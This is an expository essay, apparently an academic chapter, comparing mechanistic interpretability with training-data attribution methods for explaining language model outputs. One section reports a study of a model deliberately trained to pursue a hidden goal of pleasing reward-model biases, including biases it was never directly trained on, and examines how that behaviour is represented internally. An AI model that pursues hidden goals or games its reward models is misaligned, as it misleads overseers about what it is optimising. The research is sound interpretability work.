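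In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a related method on a fact that seems to take two steps to recall. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, as a person would, or had merely memorized a similar sentence.

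They began with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which internal units were active on this prompt and how strongly each one affected the others and the output. Single neurons make poor units for this diagram because many respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. It has 30 million units called *features*, many of which respond to one recognizable thing. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on Anthropic's interpretability site, Transformer Circuits Thread, explains how to build the substitute. Because the substitute is imperfect, the graph also includes "error nodes" for what the features miss. The researchers then simplified the graph by deleting the weak connections and grouping similar features by hand. In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital",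 activated features that promote the word "Austin".

Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers then tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it gave completions that were not capitals. The model answered "Sacramento" when they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas.

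The swap changed neither the weights nor the prompt, which still contained the word "Dallas", so it is good evidence that Haiku's answer depended on an internal state about Texas. But the swap could only work because the weights already connected California and "capital" to Sacramento, and the experiment does not explain why they did.

The graph also doesn't fully rule out memorization. It contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both. They don't establish what kind of text produced either route. The direct connection could come from articles that mention several Texan cities, or from quiz questions with this answer. Finding out would require removing each kind of text in turn and retraining. Lindsey and colleagues list a related open question, which is whether the number of steps a model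 can take internally depends on how often each step occurs in its training data.

Later work describes the mechanism in more detail, but none of it varies the training data. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reproduced the Dallas case in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, using its own neurons instead of a trained substitute. Small sets of neurons handled single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires altering many neurons, although most of them concern something related to the fact. The original graphs also did not explain how the model moves information from one word to another (its attention patterns), which a later post on the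 Transformer Circuits Thread adds.

### Guessing the history from the mechanism

Researchers who find a mechanism often also explain how it arose. Lindsey and colleagues did so for a model that another team had deliberately given a hidden goal. That team had trained it on documents about a fictional study of reward models, the networks that grade answers during reinforcement learning. According to the documents, reward models have odd preferences, such as chocolate in every recipe or a rhyme about the poem at the end of every poem. The team then trained the model to satisfy some of these preferences, and it came to satisfy the ones they had held back too.

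Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that, in ordinary text, was active almost only at mentions of the study or the preferences. The feature was active in all 100 short questions and statements when they laid these out as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, but in only one without that layout. Suppressing this feature and several related ones lowered the probability that the model would begin an extra rhyme from about 48 percent to about 12 percent. The researchers conclude that the link between the dialogue format and the preferences most likely formed during fine-tuning, when the model learned to act as the assistant.

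That is plausible, but the suppression experiment is not evidence of when the link formed, because the result would have been the same if the link had formed earlier. The evidence for the date is what the researchers knew about the training, including that the dialogues came late. They could check the date by looking for the link in a copy of the model saved before fine-tuning. To find out whether the demonstrations of biased answers produced the link, they would have to repeat the fine-tuning without those demonstrations.

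Knowing the training history also helped the researchers interpret the mechanism. Nobody had trained the model to add rhymes about its poems, so it could not have learned this from direct practice, and a general tendency to please reward models was the better explanation. By contrast, the developers had trained it to recommend chocolate, and the graph for that behavior showed a weaker route through the reward-model features and a stronger one from ordinary cooking features straight to "chocolate".

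A mechanism may develop at more than one stage of training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with the same models' neurons before fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training. The pre-training data may then explain why a neuron promotes certain words, and the fine-tuning data why a new kind of prompt activates it.

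### Contrasts and repairs

The question "Why did the model answer Austin?" is incomplete without an alternative to compare Austin with. If the alternative is Sacramento, a good answer is that the Texas features were active and the California features were not. If the alternative is Houston, a larger city that a model with little knowledge of state capitals might name, one can describe the route through Texas, but only training can explain why the model has a route that ends in Austin.

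| | Weights fixed, activation changed | Prompt fixed, training data changed |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | How this model gets from the prompt to the answer | Why training produced a model that answers this prompt in this way |
| Typical contrast | Austin rather than Sacramento, because Texas features were active | Austin rather than Houston, because the data included certain texts |
| Time of the cause | While the model computes the answer | During training, before anyone sent the prompt |
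| Repair it supports | Suppress or strengthen a component, or edit the weights | Remove, correct or add data and train again |

Suppose the 6 in (2, 6) was a typing error for 2. Retraining with the correct point (2, 2) would give a weight of 1 and correct predictions for every input, including 3 at x = 3. Subtracting 4 from the faulty model's output would also give 3 at x = 3, but it would give 0.67 instead of 2 at x = 2, and −4 instead of 0 at x = 0. Setting the weight to 1 by hand would work as well as retraining, but only if one knew that 1 was the right value, which here can be learned only from the data.

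*Steering*, which adds a fixed quantity to a language model's activations, resembles the subtraction. It is quick and reversible, and it doesn't require finding the faulty data. Some model designs make it easier. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built models whose output is the sum of a remainder and contributions from a few active "prototypes", each close to a cluster of training examples. They could remove an unwanted behavior by suppressing a prototype, without further training or a measurable loss in text quality. But the prototype is still in the model, so the behavior may return if someone stops suppressing it.

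Changing a model's weights does not guarantee a deeper repair. "Unlearning" methods train a finished model to forget hazardous material, but Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Removing data before training can also fail if the developer removes the wrong data. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, discusses models that learn from another model's responses and pick up its unwanted traits. This can happen even after developers filter out every document that obviously shows the trait.

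A developer investigating an incident may need both kinds of explanation. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term project of reverse-engineering whole networks and now spends more time monitoring models and finding the root causes of unwanted behavior. These investigations often depend on learning what was happening inside the model when it acted and which parts of the context affected its decision. These answers may be enough to stop the behavior in the current model. They are less useful for the next model, which will have new weights but may well learn from much of the same data.

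### Do fixed weights make the data idle?

There is an argument that training data explain nothing about a finished model's output. The weights and the prompt fix the probability of every possible next token, so the data make no further difference. Any two training sets that lead to the same weights lead to the same responses. A model trained on the single point (3, 7) has the weight 21/9 = 7/3, so it makes the same predictions as the three-point model. A network's random starting weights could even equal those of a trained model, though this is extremely unlikely, and the network would then give the same answers without having learned from any data. Philosophers say that the weights *screen off* the data from the output.

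The premises are correct, but they don't show that the training data play no part in explaining the output. Any cause that works entirely through an intermediate is screened off by it, meaning that the cause makes no further difference once the intermediate is fixed. Dretske's rat presses the lever because the light produces a certain neural state. If an experimenter held that state fixed, switching off the light wouldn't affect the pressing, even though the light normally triggers it. Similarly, a language model's final-layer activations at the last token, together with the output weights, determine the probabilities of the next token. Once they are given, neither the prompt nor the Texas features make any further difference. If the argument ruled out the training data as part of the explanation, it would also rule out the prompt and Lindsey and colleagues' explanation of "Austin".

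The underlying mistake is to treat every cause as a direct cause. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* adopts an interventionist account of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while every other variable stays fixed. If the weights are among the variables, the training data are not a direct cause of the response, because changing the data while the weights stay fixed would not change the response. The data are still an indirect cause, because changing them changes the weights, which changes the response.

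The argument does show that experiments on the finished model alone can't determine its training history. No choice of inputs would reveal whether the weight 7/3 came from three points or from (3, 7) alone, even though only the three-point dataset contains a point, (2, 6), to correct.

Someone who could work out a model's responses from its weights would therefore learn nothing more about those responses from its history. Nobody can do this for every prompt with a large model, so its history is still useful evidence about how it behaves now. For example, a developer who learns that some training questions contained a planted phrase knows to try prompts containing that phrase first.

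### What a score for one prompt explains

Training-data attribution often measures the response to one prompt, so it may seem to explain only one output, as the Dallas graph does.

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on different days, because it usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A model that gives "Austin" a probability of 0.9 might answer "Austin" on Monday and something else on Tuesday. The prompt, the weights and every training document's score for "Austin" are the same on both days. The scores can help explain why the probability is 0.9, but not why the unlikely answer came up on Tuesday, which was due to the random draw. Like other structuring causes, the data explain only the model's standing disposition to respond to this prompt in a certain way.

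A disposition to respond to one prompt can be very narrow, though. In the regression model, removing (2, 6) changes the prediction by −4/3 times the input. The effect is −4 at x = 3 and zero at x = 0, so someone who tested only x = 0 would conclude that the point had no effect. Testing any other single input would be enough to calculate the effect at every input. Effects in language models follow no such simple rule, and a document that matters for one wording of a question may matter less for another.

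Researchers can address this by measuring a broader behavior, such as the average log-probability of the correct answer over many questions about state capitals. This is easy with influence functions, because a document's estimated effect on the average is the average of its estimated effects on the individual questions. Researchers need a result of this broader kind to claim that certain documents are the reason a model knows state capitals, since a high score on the Dallas prompt alone would support a claim only about that prompt.

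### Circuits as part of the structure

Explanations in terms of activations can be general too. Arora and colleagues define a *circuit* as a small part of a model's network of computations that underlies the model's behavior on some task. Its nodes are units such as neurons, and its edges are the causal influences between them. Both may vary with the input.

The attribution score used to find important neurons is each neuron's activation times the slope of the output with respect to that activation, computed after replacing the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations. In the regression model, the corresponding product is 3 × 7/3, where 3 is the input and 7/3 is the weight learned in training. An attribution score for a single prompt therefore mixes an effect of the trigger with a part of the structure, and we can't tell from the score alone how much comes from each.

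Circuits that hold up across many prompts are different. Arora and colleagues looked for one that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The measured behavior m was the difference in logits between the right and the wrong form of the verb. They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs. In the test they set all neurons outside the circuit to their average activations and computed

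faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m with everything intact − m with nothing intact).

A faithful circuit scores 1, which means it performs the whole task alone. In the reverse test, the circuit was disabled and the other neurons were left intact, so the ideal score was 0. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to the ideal score on both tests.

These 200 neurons and their connections are part of the model's structure, like the wiring of the thermostat. They are not a triggering cause, because they are there whether or not anyone sends a prompt. Nor are they a structuring cause, since they can't have brought themselves about. Finding a circuit like this makes the historical question more precise, because we can then ask what in training connected these neurons in this way instead of why the model gets its verbs right.

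Not every part of the structure will have the kind of history that Dretske described. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that the weights are the natural place to look for a description of a network that holds in every context. But a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and researchers think this produces strong connections that are useless or even harmful. Two features may have such a connection even though they never occur together in real text. That connection would exist because the network had too few dimensions, not because a regularity in the data rewarded it.

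Interpretability methods, including causal ones, can also produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have a structure and respond to inputs but have learned nothing. A convincing circuit diagram is therefore weak evidence that training built the circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and got apparently significant brain activity from the standard analysis. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives, and an untrained network of the same design is an obvious one to include.

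### One mathematics, two kinds of opacity

Both kinds of attribution study the same function f(x; θ(D)), which helps explain why they use similar mathematics. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should treat them as one field, together with methods that credit an output to parts of the input. All three kinds of method score parts of the input, the training data or the model by removing parts, following gradients or fitting a linear approximation. Covering a patch of a picture with a gray square, leaving out a training example and disabling a neuron are all removals. COAR, which closely resembles datamodels, predicts the effect of disabling a set of model components by adding up their scores.

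One practical advantage of the proposal is that a solution to a problem in one area, such as scores that vary from run to run, may carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues also expect the three kinds of attribution to complement each other. For instance, a model may seem to ignore a sensitive part of its input while some of its neurons encode a biased pattern. They conclude that the methods differ much more in perspective than in technique.

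That seems right about the techniques, but the "perspective" includes the difference between a triggering and a structuring cause, and that difference is no smaller because the formulas are similar. The word "removal" also makes the interventions sound more alike than they are. Disabling a neuron leaves all the weights unchanged, while leaving out a training example can change every weight in the network, including those shaped mostly by other examples.

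The two kinds of explanation also address different kinds of ignorance. A model is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is *training-opaque* if they can't say how its weights came from its training data. A simple spam filter that stores one probability for each of a million words is inference-opaque, because nobody can survey a million numbers, but it isn't training-opaque, because anyone can recompute each probability by counting words in the data. A network with only two weights behaves in ways that are easy to understand, but it can still be training-opaque. If its developers trained it on small batches in random order and kept no record of the order, nobody can reconstruct how training produced its weights, unless training would have reached the same weights in any order.

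Large language models are opaque both in how they compute a response and in how training shaped them, and reducing one kind of opacity need not reduce the other. A perfect map of Haiku's circuits would not make its training any less opaque. Retraining reduces training-opacity only partly, because it can show that the response would have been different without a document but may not show how that document changed the weights.

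Philosophers who favor mechanistic explanation could reply that knowing the circuits is enough. A mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts and how they interact to produce its behavior, and anyone who has one can control the system, as the experiment with Sacramento shows. A physiologist can explain how a heart pumps blood without mentioning evolution, and it's hard to see why a network should be different. This is a good reply if the question is how the model produces its answers. But it doesn't answer someone who asks why the model works this way rather than another, just as a circuit diagram wouldn't answer the visitor who wonders why a thermostat opens the garage door.

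*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) defends the pluralist view that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which is the real level, and the paper argues that the best division of a network likewise depends on whether one wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception. The paper is about different descriptions of a mechanism, but its reasoning extends to mechanistic and historical explanations, since someone who wants to stop a behavior today has a different aim from someone choosing the data for the next model.

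This pluralism doesn't make the two explanations independent. If Haiku answers "Austin" by way of Texas, then texts that connect Texas with Austin should have mattered in training. If someone removed all such texts and retrained, and the new model still answered "Austin" by the same route, then either the route came from other data or the researchers misunderstood what the Texas features do. That result would be a reason to revise at least one of the explanations.

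The mechanist also has an advantage in evidence. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, they intervened on the same network whose answer they wanted to explain, and they could restore its original state and try again. Nobody can do this with training, because retraining without a document produces a second network. We can learn about the first by comparing them only if they differ solely because of that document.

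## Do the scores describe how this particular model was made?

An influence function doesn't require a second network, because its formula uses only the finished weights and the data. It doesn't use the starting weights, the order of the examples or the intermediate weights from training. The result may therefore describe how the finished model would react to a change in its data, rather than what an example did to it during training.

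### Scores for examples a model never saw

The model trained only on (3, 7) has the same weight as the three-point model. The influence function gives (2, 6) a score in this model too, although the point was not in its training data. The slope of the loss on (2, 6) is still −8/3, and H is now 9, the square of the only training input. Giving (2, 6) a small weight in the loss would raise the prediction at x = 3 at a rate of 3 × (1/9) × (8/3), or 8/9. This score correctly describes what would happen if someone added the point, but it is not evidence that the point was in the training data.

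Anyone who downloads a finished model has only its final weights. For this situation, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) distinguishes an example's contribution from the model's sensitivity to it. The contribution is what the example did during training, and Wei, Padhi and colleagues see no way to "go back in time" and determine it from the final weights. Sensitivity is how the finished model would respond to further training with and without the example. To measure it, they train the finished model further on all the data and, separately, on all the data except the example, then compare the results, averaging over random orders of the data. The comparison cancels the effect of training for longer.

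Wei and colleagues argue that influence functions and gradient similarity are better understood as estimates of this sensitivity than as estimates of the effect of retraining. In their tests on tables, images and text, gradient similarity was sometimes very accurate at estimating the effect of a little further training, but it became less accurate as that training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never matched the best accuracy of gradient similarity.

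### What an influence function approximates

Sensitivity would still be good evidence about history if a finished model were most sensitive to the examples that shaped it most. A model with two weights shows why this can fail. It predicts y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, starts from θ = (0, 0), and has two training examples. Example *a* has input (1, 1) and target 2, and example *b* has input (1, 0) and target 3.

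Training on both examples until the loss is zero gives θ = (3, −1), so the prediction for the input (1, 0) is 3. Without *b*, gradient descent from the same start changes both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), where the prediction is 1. The leave-one-out effect of *b* is therefore −2. If we instead continue training from the finished weights without *b*, nothing changes, because the model already fits *a* perfectly. The influence function also gives *b* a score of zero, because the slope of the loss on *b* is zero once the model fits it. Both methods show no effect even though *b* is the reason the model predicts 3 rather than 1.

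Researchers call retraining from the original starting weights a *cold start* and continuing from the finished weights a *warm start*. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) identifies the gap between the two as one of five differences between leave-one-out retraining and the usual influence estimate. Two of the five are ordinary errors that arise because the formula extrapolates from a rate of change and the software solves the resulting equations only approximately. The other three arise because the estimate measures something different from leave-one-out retraining. It assumes a warm start, its damping penalizes movement away from the finished weights, and it leaves out the changes that further training would bring to an unfinished network regardless of which example was removed.

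Bae and colleagues measured all five in models from logistic regression to a small language model. All were small in logistic regression, while in the neural networks the three changes of question accounted for most of the discrepancy. They then defined the quantity that influence functions do approximate, the *proximal Bregman response function*. For finished weights θₛ, it is the θ that minimizes

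(1/n) Σ D(θ, θₛ; zᵢ) − ε ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖².

D measures how far the outputs on a training example have moved from those of the finished network, and ε is 1/n when z is removed. The last term comes from damping. The result is the local change that Grosse and colleagues adopted as their target for large language models.

In one experiment, they removed single random examples from a set of handwritten digits and compared the change in test loss under three procedures with the influence estimates. The rank correlations were as follows:

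| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They removed only 20 examples per network, so the smaller correlations are very uncertain, but the contrast between the first and last columns is clear. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than what people had assumed, and that the estimates are still useful for tasks such as finding mislabeled examples. A mislabeled example may well stand out in the finished network. For a historical explanation, though, the near-zero correlations with cold-start retraining are a serious problem, because retraining is how we check whether an example made a difference.

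### Adding up the steps of a run

A different approach is to keep accounts while the model is training. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which credits each training example with the changes that occurred at the steps that used it. If training uses one example per step, the influence of z on a test example z′ is

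Σ [ℓ(z′; θₜ) − ℓ(z′; θₜ₊₁)], summed over the steps t that used z.

The scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the fall in the loss on z′ between the start and the end of training.

The same accounting works for any measured behavior. In the two-weight model, every step on *a* changes both weights equally, while steps on *b* change only θ₁. Since θ₂ ends at −1, the steps on *a* must have lowered θ₁ by 1 in total and the steps on *b* raised it by 4. TracIn therefore gives *b* a score of +4 and *a* a score of −1, which add up to the actual rise in the prediction from 0 to 3.

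These credits describe what happened in the run, not what would change if an example were removed. Retraining without *b* lowers the prediction by 2 rather than 4, and retraining without *a* leaves it at 3, because the steps on *b* alone bring it there. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that most methods define influence by changing the training set, whereas TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the weights over time. An example can therefore have a large TracIn score without meeting the requirement of difference.

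The exact version is impractical because it requires choosing the test examples before training and processing the data one example at a time. Pruthi and colleagues approximate the change at a step by the step size times the dot product of two gradients, η ∇ℓ(z′; θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z; θₜ). For a small digit classifier, these approximations had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. A further shortcut adds up the products at a few *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in the run.

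The checkpoint version loses some of the history. It ignores the order in which the run used the examples, which Pruthi and colleagues consider an improvement in one sense, since another run would use a different order. It can also score an example that was never in the data, by estimating its effect if training had used it at each checkpoint. Still, checkpoints contain information that the final weights alone lack, such as whether an example helped early in training and hindered later. In the digit experiment, one checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last one did. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) reports that one example's influence on another can peak sharply or change sign as a network moves from one stage of learning to the next.

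### Differentiating through the run

To estimate what would have happened without an example, one has to follow its effect through all the later steps. *Unrolled differentiation* does this. Multiply the loss on z by 1 − ε wherever z occurs in training, so that ε = 0 is the actual run and ε = 1 removes z. Let rₜ be the rate at which the weights at step t change with ε. Differentiating the update rule gives a recursion, which Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, use to compute the result alongside training:

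rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ + (η/B) δₜ ∇ℓ(z; θₜ), with r₀ = 0.

B is the number of examples in a batch, Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss, I is the identity matrix, and δₜ is 1 if the batch contains z and 0 otherwise. The last term is the direct effect of weakening z at this step. The first term carries earlier effects forward, and the curvature of the loss determines how much of them remains. After the last step T, the estimated change in the measured behavior from removing z is ∇fᵀ r_T.

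In the one-weight model, suppose training starts at θ = 0 and makes one pass through the three points, one point per step, with η = 0.1. If (2, 6) comes first, its direct effect is r = 0.1 × 2 × (0 − 6) = −1.2. Each of the two later steps on (1, 1) multiplies this by 0.9, which leaves −0.972. The prediction at x = 3 would therefore be 2.92 lower without the step on (2, 6). If (2, 6) comes last, no later step reduces its effect.

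| Position of (2, 6) | Prediction at x = 3 | Change if training skips that step | Influence-function estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.49 | −2.92 | −3.68 |
| Last | 3.94 | −3.37 | −3.37 |

The recursion gives the third column exactly, because each step is linear in θ and the run uses (2, 6) only once. The influence function, computed at the final weight of each run, matches one value by coincidence and wrongly implies that the point mattered more when it came first. Its score is larger in that case because the later steps leave the model with a larger error on (2, 6).

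The recursion also implies that influence functions should work if training continues near a minimum until r stops changing. On average over batches, δₜ/B is 1/n, so the recursion becomes Hr = (1/n) ∇ℓ(z; θ). Solving for r gives the inverse-Hessian formula. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this result without assuming that the loss has only one minimum. They assume, among other conditions, that the steps shrink at a suitable rate and that the weights converge quickly enough to a local minimum.

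Their limit has one additional term, in the directions where the loss is flat. H is zero in these directions, so later steps do not erase the effects of earlier ones, and the term can depend on the whole history of the run. They found that this term hardly affected predictions in a small regression task on concrete strength, where the two methods' estimates reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. In these conditions, an influence function can give the right answer about the run without any record of it, because long training has made the run's details irrelevant to that answer.

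Developers often stop training long before then. They also train in stages, which the standard formula cannot separate. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE as a compromise. SOURCE divides the run into segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each one, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints (six in the paper's experiments). To find the effect of an example from an early segment, it multiplies the effect at the end of that segment by the share that later segments preserve. In a direction with curvature σ, K steps of size η preserve a share of about exp(−ηKσ). With 100 steps of size 0.1, that share is almost zero if σ is 1 and 99 percent if σ is 0.001. With a single segment, SOURCE reduces approximately to a damped influence function.

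### This run or the average run

Bae and colleagues designed SOURCE to estimate an average over possible orders of the data, because an example's effect on a single run "may be noisy and idiosyncratic". Training the same network twice on the same data normally produces two different models, and an example's apparent importance can differ between them. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) changed only the order of the first two pictures of one class in a small digit task. One of these pictures had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

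*Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* reports a larger discrepancy for models that generate images. This 2026 study removed clusters of training images, retrained, and found which removal had the largest effect on each generated image. Runs with different random seeds agreed on the top cluster only 25 percent of the time, compared with 8.33 percent expected by chance. The runs may have depended on different clusters, or random variation between the two networks in each comparison may often have determined which cluster ranked first.

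Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show what this randomness implies for any method that predicts a model's behavior from its data. Let f̂ be the prediction for some altered data set, f the measured behavior after one run on that data, and E the average over runs. Then

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²].

A method that predicts the average correctly reduces the first term to zero. The second term is the variation between runs, and no method that uses only the choice of data can reduce it. With the noise that Vary and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10, even a perfect prediction of the average would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the outputs of single runs. For a text classifier based on the language model BERT, which had much less noise, the limit is about 0.92.

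Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by fixing the starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness. The measured behavior then depends only on how heavily each training example is weighted, so one can ask how this specific model would have behaved if the data had been different. They call this *single-model* attribution. Their method, MAGIC, computes the exact derivative of the measured behavior with respect to every example's weight. It works backward through the training run from the finished model, reloading the model's weights and the batch at each step and adding up what each example contributed.

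They tested MAGIC by removing a random 1 percent of the data, retraining with the same random choices, and comparing the results with the predictions. For a ResNet-9 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, an open language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

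Part of this advantage comes from the choice of target. TRAK is designed to predict the average over runs, and EK-FAC estimates a local response, but the test compared both with one particular run. Single-model predictions are still the relevant ones for a model's own history, and MAGIC makes them well. MAGIC can also be used to predict the average, because averaging perfect single-model predictions over many seeds would give perfect predictions of the average. Single-model predictions can't be recovered from predictions of the average.

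MAGIC follows the whole training run, but its scores are still rates of change, so they become less accurate as the share of removed data grows to 20 percent. The two-weight model is an extreme case. If training continued to a perfect fit, any positive weight on *b* would lead to the same finished model, so MAGIC would give *b* a score of zero even though removing it lowers the prediction by 2.

The method also requires that small changes in the examples' weights have smoothly varying effects on the result. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, but developers can often modify them to meet it. One simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores don't cover the data from those steps. Likewise, the Gemma experiment covers only the fine-tuning data, so it can't explain anything the model learned in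 pre-training.

Each measured behavior needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the total computation by running passes for combinations of many predictions and estimating each prediction's scores from the results. In tests on a ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million weights, their method was more accurate than the alternatives for the same number of passes.

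### Singular and general claims

Philosophers distinguish general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from singular ones, such as "smoking caused this person's lung cancer". Estimates that average over training runs support general claims about a training procedure. They also give some evidence about a single model, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much the runs differ.

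Panda and colleagues give an example in which removing one data point always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 percentage point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest. The average effect is the same. The first point lowered accuracy in every run, so the general claim about its effect also holds for any particular model. For the second, someone with one trained model still has to find out whether it came from a run in which the point mattered. Panda and colleagues treat influence as a hypothesis-testing problem, asking how easily one could tell from the results of training whether a point had been in the data.

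An example can also matter a great deal even if its average effect is close to zero. If a document raised the probability of an answer in half of all runs and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, its average effect would be zero, but it would have changed the result of every run. For this reason, Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose comparing the whole distribution of results with and without an example, which they call *distributional* attribution. One can compare the two distributions by their averages, their variances, or the Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far the results in the first would have to be moved to turn it into the second.

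In a small regression experiment, removing one training point shifted the average prediction at a chosen input more than removing any other. Removing a different point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions of separately trained networks vary much more. An attribution based on the average would largely miss this second effect. In a classifier of handwritten digits, removing certain training examples changed the variance of the results a lot and the average only a little, and retraining confirmed these predicted effects.

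This view suggests another reason for the poor match between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining. Removing one example from a large data set barely changes the distribution of results, so a comparison of a few retrained networks mostly reflects chance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". But noise can't explain the whole mismatch. Nothing is random in the two-weight model, yet the influence function gives *b* a score of zero when the true effect is −2.

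Distributional attribution gives a fuller general claim, but it doesn't show what happened in one run. A claim about a particular run has to specify what stays the same when an example is removed. MAGIC leaves the example's place in the batch empty and keeps everything else in place. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) tests the effect of a training stage by going back to the last checkpoint before it, skipping the stage, and running the next one with the same data and schedule. To remove a single faulty batch, it repeats the run without that update but advances the step-size schedule as if the update had taken place. Other choices would be reasonable and could give different results, so a claim about a particular run is definite only relative to such a choice. The problem is worse if the model's behavior affects which data it receives later, as *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026)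 points out.

### A network without a past

A thought experiment by Ludwig helps to sort these methods. Suppose you became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes. Ludwig thinks you would still find it entirely natural to explain what this person did by citing reasons. On Dretske's account, that explanation would be false, because the person's internal states never gained control of behavior through learning. Ludwig concludes that ordinary explanations by reasons are not about structuring causes. Some people think that thoughts require a past, but Ludwig replies that the person could instead have existed for 30 years, as long as the person's dispositions did not come from recruitment.

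A network's random starting weights could happen to equal those of a trained language model. Researchers could trace the untrained network's answer "Austin" through the same Texas features, and their explanation would be as good as it is for the trained model. But text about Texas played no part in producing the untrained network's features. If a method gives both networks the same scores, those scores can't by themselves be a record of training.

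| What the method uses | Examples | Result for the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights and a set of data | Influence functions, gradient similarity | The same scores as for the trained model |
| Data and a training procedure | Datamodels, retraining averaged over runs | The same scores, because neither network plays a part in them |
| Checkpoints from the run | TracIn with checkpoints, SOURCE | No scores, because there are no checkpoints |
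| Every step of the run | Unrolled differentiation, MAGIC | No scores, because there are no steps |

Scores in the first two rows can provide some historical evidence, but only if we know from other sources that the model learned from certain data in the usual way. Given that knowledge, an averaged retraining effect makes it more probable that a document mattered in that model's run.

Using the training run is also not quite enough to make a score describe how the model was made. Checkpoint TracIn has no score for the twin, but it can give a trained model a score for a document that the model never saw. Unrolled differentiation gives such a document a score of zero, because δₜ is zero at every step. Of the methods in the table, only those in the last row depend on both whether the model was trained and whether the example was part of that training.

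Whether or not Ludwig's case refutes Dretske's theory of reasons, someone could grant that we explain the five-minute-old person's actions by reasons and still ask how an ordinary person came to have the same dispositions. The five-minute-old person didn't acquire them by learning. Attribution methods are useful for historical explanation only if they address how dispositions were acquired.

### Different histories, similar behavior

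The twin is hypothetical, but real networks with different training histories can come to behave much alike. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then received identical further training on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

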